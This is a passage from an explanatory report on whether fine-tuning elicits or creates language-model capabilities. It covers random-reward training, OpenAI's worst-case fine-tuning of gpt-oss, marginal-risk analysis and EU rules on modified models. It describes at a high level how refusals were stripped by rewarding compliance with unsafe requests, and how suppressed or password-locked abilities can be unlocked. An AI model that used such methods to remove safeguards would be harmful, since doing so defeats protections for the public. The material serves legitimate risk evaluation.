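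Other researchers suspect memorization. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) confirms that random rewards help the Qwen model on MATH500 but not the Llama model, and attributes such results to test problems in the pretraining data. If so, training would have revealed remembered answers rather than skill at mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, which the Qwen model can't have memorized, rewards not based on correct answers changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. However, Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which is evidence against a purely memory-based explanation.

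The size of the gains is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results, and argue that the papers understated what the base models could do. If they are right, a better prompt would account for part of the improvement. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of the gains as unsettled, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. One of the competing explanations it gives is that the clipping effect is too small to matter and stronger models benefit from random rewards whatever their family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) likewise argues that contamination can't be the whole explanation.

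*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards as a method of elicitation. The researchers train a model with these rewards to measure how much its performance can improve without feedback about correctness. Like the random noise that Tice and colleagues added to weights, random rewards can't supply a missing skill, so a gain is good evidence that the model already had the skill. A model that doesn't improve may still have the skill, because the rewards don't direct training toward it.

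### How a reward multiplies probabilities

Li and Liu offer a general account of these results. Many training set-ups include a penalty for moving away from the base model, and the algorithm tries to maximize

average reward − *β* × divergence from the base model,

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / *β*) / *Z*,

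where *Z* is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies the probability of each answer by an amount that depends on its reward.

Suppose a right answer has a reward of 1, every other answer has a reward of 0, and the base model gives the right answer 0.1% of the time. The odds of a right answer after training are

(0.001 / 0.999) × exp(1 / *β*).

For the right answer to reach 50%, the odds must be 1, so exp(1 / *β*) must be 999. This gives *β* = 1 / ln 999, or about 0.145. A test with one attempt per problem would show the model going from near-certain failure to success half the time, although the base model could already give the answer. Smaller values of *β* have much larger effects:

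| *β* | Answer that starts at 0.1% | Answer that starts at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | about 3 in a billion |
| 0.145 | 50% | about 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 96% | about 1 in 45,000 |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 33% |

The formula explains how a rare success can suddenly become common, but not why training sometimes narrows the range of problems a model can solve. According to the formula, training with these rewards can only raise the chance of a right answer to each problem, so pass@k should never fall. Yue and colleagues found that it did fall, even on the training problems. A likely reason is that the model uses the same weights for all problems, so an update that helps with one can hurt another.

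Real training also falls far short of the best possible solution. In the experiment that tracked pass@1 on the training problems, Yue and colleagues left out the penalty, in effect setting *β* to 0. The best possible solution would then be right every time, but accuracy reached only 42.5%. One obstacle is that the algorithm can reinforce only the answers it samples. With eight attempts per problem, an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in about one group in 125, and an answer with a probability of one in a billion appears in about one group in 125 million.

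### Accessible support

Li and Liu therefore define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviors it can practically produce with a limited amount of sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviors within this set more reliable, while creation enlarges the set. They distinguish four situations, or regimes:

- **Demonstration-covered elicitation.** The model already produces the behavior easily, and the training examples show it clearly. Learning an answer format often belongs here.
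- **Tail reweighting.** The behavior is rare in a single attempt but appears among many. Most of Yue and colleagues' results fit this description.
- **Barrier-crossing discovery.** Success requires a series of unlikely steps, so ordinary sampling rarely gets to the end. The model needs help such as search, feedback on intermediate steps, or tools.
- **Unsupported behavior.** The base model gives the behavior no probability at all, so there is nothing to reinforce. Only new information or a different learning process can help.

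The last situation, taken literally, never arises in an ordinary language model. The model's final step gives every token a probability above zero, so any sequence of tokens can appear, even a correct proof from a network with random weights. Li and Liu acknowledge this and therefore refer to what a model can *practically* produce. Yue and colleagues also acknowledge that random tokens would eventually contain a correct solution.

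The boundary between elicitation and creation therefore depends on the sampling budget an evaluator chooses. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts and reinforcement learning makes it succeed half the time. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers from the base model has only a 1% chance of seeing a success, and will probably conclude that training created the ability. One who samples a million will almost certainly see a success and conclude that training elicited it. The model and the training are the same in both cases. Li and Liu say that accessible support depends on the compute budget, the sampling method and the checking method, but they don't say what budget to use. A limit on the number of fine-tuning examples has the same weakness.

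Whether a behavior is rare or behind a barrier also depends on how solutions are checked and which problems the model trains on. If a solution needs five steps and the model gets each right one time in ten, a complete solution takes 100,000 attempts on average. The model needs only about 50 single-step attempts if a program can check each step and keep the correct ones. Training on easier problems can help in a similar way, as when Yuan and colleagues' model practiced on problems with two functions before it attempted problems with five.

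Success within a large sampling budget doesn't show that the base model had the capability in the ordinary sense. Harding and Sharadin require reliable success, and a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts is not reliable. Combining the model with a program that recognizes right answers makes a reliable system, since 10,000 attempts would almost always include a success. But the checker supplies part of this ability, much as the grammar book did when Gemini translated Kalamang. Someone who can't tell the right answer from the 999 wrong ones can't use the base model's rare success, so reinforcement learning gives them something they could not have got by sampling from the base model.

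## Fine-tuning gpt-oss before its release

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone with enough skill and computing power could then train them further, so OpenAI tried this itself before the release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning the larger model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, biology and cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Wallace as saying that the goal was a rough "upper bound" on the harm adversaries could do. The team left out AI self-improvement, a third area that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level there and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

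### The imagined adversary

Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary who had skilled engineers, specialist training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They took on this role themselves, mostly using the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

They first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. This cut refusals to nearly zero, and the model could keep its scores on general science questions. Then they tried to raise its abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the task on which it was furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits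 a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

They compared the result with o3, a stronger OpenAI model whose weights are not public, and with three open-weight models that they did not fine-tune: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The threshold came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks. In biology, a model has "High" capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Nobody can safely test that directly, so OpenAI used mostly harmless substitute tests and compared the model's scores with those of human experts.

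### The results

The table combines the main biology results with the expert scores in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). An expert at the 80th percentile does better than 80% of the experts tested.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above it |
| Practical know-how that is seldom written down | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
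| ProtocolQA: mistakes in published lab procedures | 42% (median), 54% (OpenAI's main baseline) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: mistakes in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below it |

Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical know-how and lower than o3 on the other three tests. In further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

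In cybersecurity, the training hardly helped. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance, and the score stayed below o3's. No model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and more elaborate ways of choosing the model's next step added at most four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

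OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either area. OpenAI then released the weights.

### What the scores measured

Removing the refusals mostly revealed what the model could already do. The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. With only its refusals removed, it could apparently give substantive answers on every topic in the test.

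The browser, like the Kalamang grammar book, supplies information from outside the model, so a score with browsing reflects the model and the web together. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals.

The specialist data could have taught the model something new, since practice at finding mistakes in lab procedures closely resembles the tests of that skill. This would be a flaw in an experiment meant to measure only what the original model knew, but it makes sense for estimating an upper bound on what the model could do. The model never refused ProtocolQA questions, so removing refusals can't account for any gain there. Even with the extra practice, it fell short of the experts.

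The cybersecurity experiment is easier to interpret. The original model never refused these tasks, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time, so the result mainly reflects the effect of training on the challenges, which was small. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches, problems that are not specific to hacking.

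OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. If this had left large gaps in the model's knowledge, fine-tuning might have had to fill them. To check, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. It did no better on biology than gpt-oss, so the cut apparently removed little that mattered to these tests, unlike the much stricter filtering that O'Brien and colleagues studied. But o4-mini is only a rough control, since the two models may differ in other ways.

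### Why OpenAI didn't need to know

OpenAI could decide whether to release gpt-oss without separating the model's own ability from what the company's engineers, data and tools had added. If the model with these additions falls short of a threshold, the model alone does too.

Comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models also doesn't require knowing whether fine-tuning revealed or conferred a capability. Suppose fine-tuning raises gpt-oss from 30% to 45% on some test, and another downloadable model already scores 44%. Releasing gpt-oss then gives an attacker about one more point, whether fine-tuning revealed the other 14 or conferred them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the worst case for the other models by not fine-tuning them. This makes the comparison stricter on gpt-oss, because an attacker could presumably improve the other models too.

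The result of this comparison depended partly on timing. At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the work, and OpenAI judged that they had caught up. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss was significantly ahead of all three open-weight models even before fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available. The later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls the net new harm "limited".

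The answer would have mattered if the fine-tuned model had crossed the threshold and no other open-weight model had come close. OpenAI would then have needed to know how much of the score came from data and expertise that most attackers lack.

### The reviewers' objections

Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22 and later published its own account of the review (METR, 2025). OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Its nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve the published account. METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

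METR's main remaining objection was that OpenAI had not published which expert scores a model would have to beat to count as High. By METR's account, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a great deal depended on that test. The choice of expert scores matters because, on the test of practical know-how, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert but none beat the experts' most common answers. OpenAI first replied that it makes these decisions through a "holistic process". It later told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them.

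METR considered that OpenAI had met its other five urgent requests. For example, OpenAI had added training data that resembled ProtocolQA and separated failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability. It had also created TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are not available online. Since o3 scored below the experts on that benchmark too, the case no longer depended on ProtocolQA alone.

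OpenAI turned down three recommendations that reviewers had marked urgent:

- One was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI answered that the test gave a safety signal that nothing else did.
- Another was to let the model make several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in some of them and expected little more from the rest.
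- The third was to measure how much an open model adds for someone who can already use closed models for whatever they don't refuse. OpenAI said that closed models rarely refuse the harmless substitute tasks, so the result would reveal little about real malicious ones.

### Was it the worst case?

In the model card, OpenAI describes its cybersecurity scores as likely "lower bounds on model capability", which is hard to reconcile with Wallace's "upper bound". The scores are better understood as an estimate of what one kind of adversary could achieve with one main method.

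Other adversaries might do better than Wallace and colleagues. They had fairly little training data, and none of it included previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although earlier research had found that dividing the work among several agents can help. They also didn't try adding back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. METR points out that the study excluded better-resourced organizations. A biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights, and anyone could then build on that work without paying for it.

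If gpt-oss failed at cybersecurity tasks mainly because it lacked persistence and skill with tools, an adversary might do better to train it on long computer tasks in general than on hacking puzzles. Wallace and colleagues expected little from this because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on such tasks. But other models have had room to improve. Mistral, a French developer, reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised its Mistral Large 4 from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. The size of that gain is uncertain, since Amazon (2026) got only 30.1% when it ran Mistral Large 4 on the benchmark. If both companies tested the same version, the test set-up made almost as much difference as the three weeks of training.

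### Open-weight releases in 2026

Comparable fine-tuning studies are hard to find for the large open-weight models of 2026. When Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October, it highlighted that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests, the highest rate it had measured among open models. That rate applies to the model as released, and others could presumably remove the refusals as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

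In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues present software that measures the difference by comparing a model's dangerous capabilities before and after its safeguards are removed. In Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights, this gap grew with model size. If that trend continues, a refusal rate will be an especially poor guide to the dangerous capabilities of a trillion-weight model like Mistral Large 4.

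When Amazon introduced its open-weight model Ergo in December, it mainly reported results on coding, science and office work. It promotes Ergo as a model that customers can adapt with their own data. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on several of the coding tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 (63.3% to 46.2%). Amazon could therefore argue, as OpenAI did, that a comparable model was already available. But coding scores are only indirect evidence of hacking ability, and they don't measure biological capabilities.

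In July, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). This wide gap is reassuring about the model as tested, but it doesn't show how much fine-tuning could narrow it.

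Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company announced in October that it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and planned to publish the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also advertises major advances in coding. This combination makes a fine-tuning test particularly useful. gpt-oss failed at hacking largely because it lacked general computer skills, and Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have much more of them. If Moonshot suppressed the hacking ability without removing it, a short round of training might bring it back. Even if the company removed it, a model this good at coding might relearn it quickly.

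## Whether the distinction matters for open-weight risk

If a short round of training made Kimi K3.1 Pro good at hacking, the victims would be equally badly off whether Moonshot had suppressed the ability or removed it. This suggests that all that matters is the total resources an attacker needs, compared with those needed to do the same harm without the model. The main argument for also considering the distinction comes from Donoway and colleagues, who point out that latent capabilities may take fewer resources to reveal than new ones take to teach. Since this argument is also about resources, the two positions conflict only where revealing a capability takes many resources or conferring one takes few.

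### Marginal risk

The cost-based view applies the idea of marginal risk, which comes from the wider debate about open models, to fine-tuning. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technologies, such as web search. A model that can describe a dangerous virus adds little risk if Wikipedia describes it just as well. The definition does not depend on how the model acquired its knowledge.

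Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing a particular kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defenses exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

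They checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They also worked through two examples. They judged that the models of early 2024 added little marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person.

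The US government took up the idea in July 2024, in a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. In the report's *Background* chapter, NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. Publishing the weights must increase the risk, the risk must be greater than that from other technologies and lesser AI models, and it must come from future releases beyond those already public. Most organizations that commented on the subject favored this approach, including Meta, which publishes open-weight models, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring open models but not mandating restrictions on them.

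The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right standard for judging openness. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to the comparison with existing technologies than OpenAI had in earlier releases. Tse and colleagues weigh openness against its marginal risks throughout their 2026 framework.

Suppose an attack costs *B* by the cheapest existing means and *A* with a newly published model, including the fine-tuning, the data, the hardware and the expertise. If *A* is lower than *B*, the release saves the attacker

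*B* − *A*.

If an attack costs $1 million without a newly released model and $100,000 with a fine-tuned version of it, the release saves the attacker $900,000, whether the fine-tuning revealed the ability or conferred it. If another downloadable model already makes the attack possible for $110,000, the new release saves only $10,000. The savings also depend on the target's defenses, so they can change while the weights stay the same.

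This calculation is about what a person can do with a model, which Harding and Sharadin distinguish from what the model can do. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that can't create malware itself.

Comparing each release only with what is already available can miss risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that makes an attack 20% cheaper than the previous model did. Every developer can say that its own release added little, but together they have cut the cost from $1 million to about $107,000. NTIA warns that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another. Kapoor and colleagues say their marginal risk framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits.

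### Four combinations

Revealing and conferring can each be cheap or costly, which gives four cases:

| | Cheap for an attacker | Costly for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Undoing ordinary refusal training | Undoing a lock that resists every known method |
| Conferring | Teaching an image model one person's face | Teaching a model a whole field that developers filtered out of its pretraining data |

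Both positions lead to the same judgment about two of these cases. Refusal training gives little protection once the weights are public, because the model still has the ability and anyone can bring it out cheaply. Filtering training data gives more protection, because an attacker has to find the missing material and pay for a long training run.

Whether fine-tuning reveals or confers a capability is a poor guide to risk when conferring it takes little effort. An image model has probably never been trained on a photograph of a particular private person, so it can't depict her. But it can already draw faces and bodies, so fine-tuning it on her photographs confers the ability to depict her, and an abuser may already have all the photographs needed. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in this case, although someone relying on the distinction would expect a barrier.

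Donoway and colleagues say only that the barrier to teaching a capability is higher than the barrier to eliciting one, so it can still be low. The amount of missing information is also a poor guide to how hard it is to get. A six-digit combination to a safe is only about 20 bits, but a thief can't look it up. A chemistry textbook contains millions of bits and may be free. An attacker who lacks good training examples might also get them from a stronger model, as developers do when they distill one model into another.

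The other disagreement is about abilities that are expensive to reveal. Suppose one model has a hidden ability that would cost $5 million to unlock by any known method, and another lacks the ability and would cost $5 million to teach. On the cost-based view, the two are equally safe today. Revealing an ability can be expensive even when it is weakly protected, because the attacker also has to run the model. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, and conclude that the risk of misuse at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced attackers.

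Still, a hidden capability seems more worrying over time than a missing one. If a password unlocks the capability, one leaked sentence could reduce the effort of unlocking it almost to nothing, whereas no single sentence could supply a whole field of knowledge that a model lacks.

The cost of conferring a capability can also fall sharply. Once one group has paid to train a dangerous version of a model, it can publish the new weights, and everyone else needs only to download and run them. Tse and colleagues make this point about models with their safeguards removed, and it applies equally to models trained to have new capabilities. A tuned model is a file, though, so websites can refuse to host it. Kapoor and colleagues think this is feasible for image models tailored to sexual abuse, although it can't remove copies that people already have.

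### Costs that nobody has measured

For most attacks, evaluators don't know what resources an attacker would need with and without the model. If they knew this for every attack, the distinction would add nothing to their estimate of the harm. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* calls marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" to quantify. NTIA also observes that the evidence needed to justify restricting a model may appear only after its release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still treats it as unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

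The distinction can help predict some of the missing costs, partly because a single round of training may reveal many abilities at once. Removing a model's refusals can affect every subject it refuses to discuss, and training on one task often unlocked others in the password-locked models. Suppose removing the refusals from a model with 20 dangerous abilities costs $1,000. If the model had none of those abilities and each cost $1,000 to teach, an attacker who wanted them all would pay $20,000. Evaluators who had measured the cost of only one ability would badly misjudge the total if they didn't know whether the model's abilities were hidden or absent.

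Revealing can also happen by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can unintentionally erode a model's safeguards. Such data is much less likely to teach a model specialized weapons knowledge. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, general encyclopedia articles restored suppressed biology knowledge but did not provide it to models that had never learned it. An estimate of attackers' costs does not account for such accidents.

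Third, the distinction can help evaluators compare a new model with older ones. Suppose a new model and an old one both score 30% on a dangerous task, and fine-tuning on a certain dataset raises the new model to 70%. If the dataset taught it the ability, the same data might raise the old model to 68%, so the new release adds 2 points. If the dataset only brought out an ability peculiar to the new model, the old one might reach just 35%, so the release adds 35 points. Marginal risk can therefore depend on whether the ability came from the weights or the data, even though it isn't defined in terms of either. Evaluators can measure the difference directly by fine-tuning both models on the same data. When they can't do that, evidence about the source of the ability is a reasonable substitute.

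These predictions are useful only if the evidence that a capability is latent doesn't depend on how much fine-tuning it took to elicit. Evaluators often infer that a model already had an ability because 100 examples were enough to bring it out. If they then predict that the ability takes little fine-tuning to bring out, they are only repeating the measurement. Independent evidence includes success on facts withheld from the fine-tuning data, and records of what the developer filtered out of the pretraining data or tried to suppress. Developers have most of these records, so the distinction is probably more useful to them than to outside evaluators.

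### Who is responsible

The distinction might also affect who is to blame. A company that publishes a model containing instructions for a weapon has, in a sense, published the instructions. If somebody else taught the model those instructions from their own documents, the company seems less at fault, even if the harm is the same. Kapoor and colleagues observe that there are no established norms for dividing responsibility for safety between an open model's developer and its users.

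What the developer could have foreseen seems to matter more than where the ability came from. A developer that knows anyone could teach its model to do something terrible in an afternoon can hardly excuse itself by saying that the model couldn't do it before fine-tuning. It has a better excuse if the ability was in the weights all along but so well hidden that no reasonable amount of testing would have found it. The distinction is still relevant because developers can usually test for abilities their models already have, but they can't anticipate every dataset that somebody might use for fine-tuning.

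### How rules count fine-tuning

The main rules are based mostly on the amount of training, or on how hard it would be for someone to make the model dangerous. None is based directly on whether fine-tuning reveals or confers a capability.

An early American example is the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025. As quoted by NIST, the US standards agency, the definition covers a large general-purpose model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at seriously dangerous tasks. The word "easily" makes the definition depend on how much effort the modification takes. It covers a model that someone could easily teach a dangerous ability, as well as one whose existing ability is easy to unlock, but it might leave out a model whose dangerous ability is very hard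 to unlock.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. For smaller changes, the original developer's duty to take reasonable care would have extended to the modified copies. That duty would therefore have applied whether the smaller changes conferred a capability or revealed one.

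The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", even if they publish the weights. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

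Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one, with a provider's legal duties, only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Removing a model's refusals could change its systemic risk, even though revealing an ability, unlike conferring one, might not count as a change in "capabilities" if the word is read literally.

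In practice, the Commission uses computation as an indicator. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Suppose the original was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The computation for training a given set of weights is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the modifier would have to train it on more than about 1 trillion tokens to become a provider. A hundred mushroom questions of 300 tokens each come to 30,000 tokens, less than a thirty-millionth of that threshold. Even the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used in trying to teach filtered models biology were only about 1/600 of the threshold for a model pretrained on 550 billion tokens.

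Some modifiers can't find out or estimate how much computation it took to train the original model. If the model is in the systemic-risk class, their threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Oddly, if the original training took 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a modifier who knows this has a threshold ten times as high as one who doesn't.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold, and notes that the guidelines are not legally binding. The Commission set the threshold partly because it considers that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. But small modifications can also have large effects. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reports cases in which fine-tuning an open-weight model on a fairly small dataset quickly and materially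 changed its capabilities. Whoever made such a change would normally not become a provider, whether the training had revealed the capabilities or conferred them.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, suggests comparing a model's behavior before and after modification. Evaluators could compare overall capabilities or answers to individual questions, and use the amount of computation or data only as a proxy that is easier to measure. This would catch small training runs with large effects, but it wouldn't distinguish revealing a capability from conferring one. A password-locked model behaves very differently once unlocked, although it had the ability all along. Pacchiardi and colleagues also doubt that anyone will soon be able to calculate in advance how far a given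 amount of fine-tuning could change a model. Without such a bound, developers have to rely on experiments.

Under the guidelines, a model also remains legally the same model when its original provider fine-tunes it, however much its capabilities change, but the same training by an unrelated company may produce a new one. Harding and Sharadin would count the fine-tuned model as a different model in both cases.

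The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines "model elicitation" as systematically enhancing a model so that evaluators can measure the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained". This wording covers capabilities that training confers as well as those it reveals. The code's list of possible sources of systemic risk includes weak safeguards that attackers could remove and a model's ability to learn new tasks. A model's ability to learn a dangerous skill can therefore count as a risk even if the model doesn't yet have that skill.

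The distinction matters more for another part of the code, which lets developers treat a model as "similarly safe" to one that has already passed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Unless those tests include fine-tuning, a model with a suppressed ability could score the same as one that never had it. The code also requires that there be no known differences likely to increase the risk materially, but this would exclude such a model only if the developer knew about the suppressed ability. The older model must have completed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared, so developers can't let risk build up gradually by comparing each new model with the last one they exempted.

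According to the Future of Life Institute, the code's tests must match what likely misusers could do, so the amount of fine-tuning depends on the attacker evaluators have in mind. For the separate problem of model theft, the code describes attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. OpenAI assumed a larger budget when it fine-tuned gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues also consider a well-resourced attacker. They call for more cautious capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.
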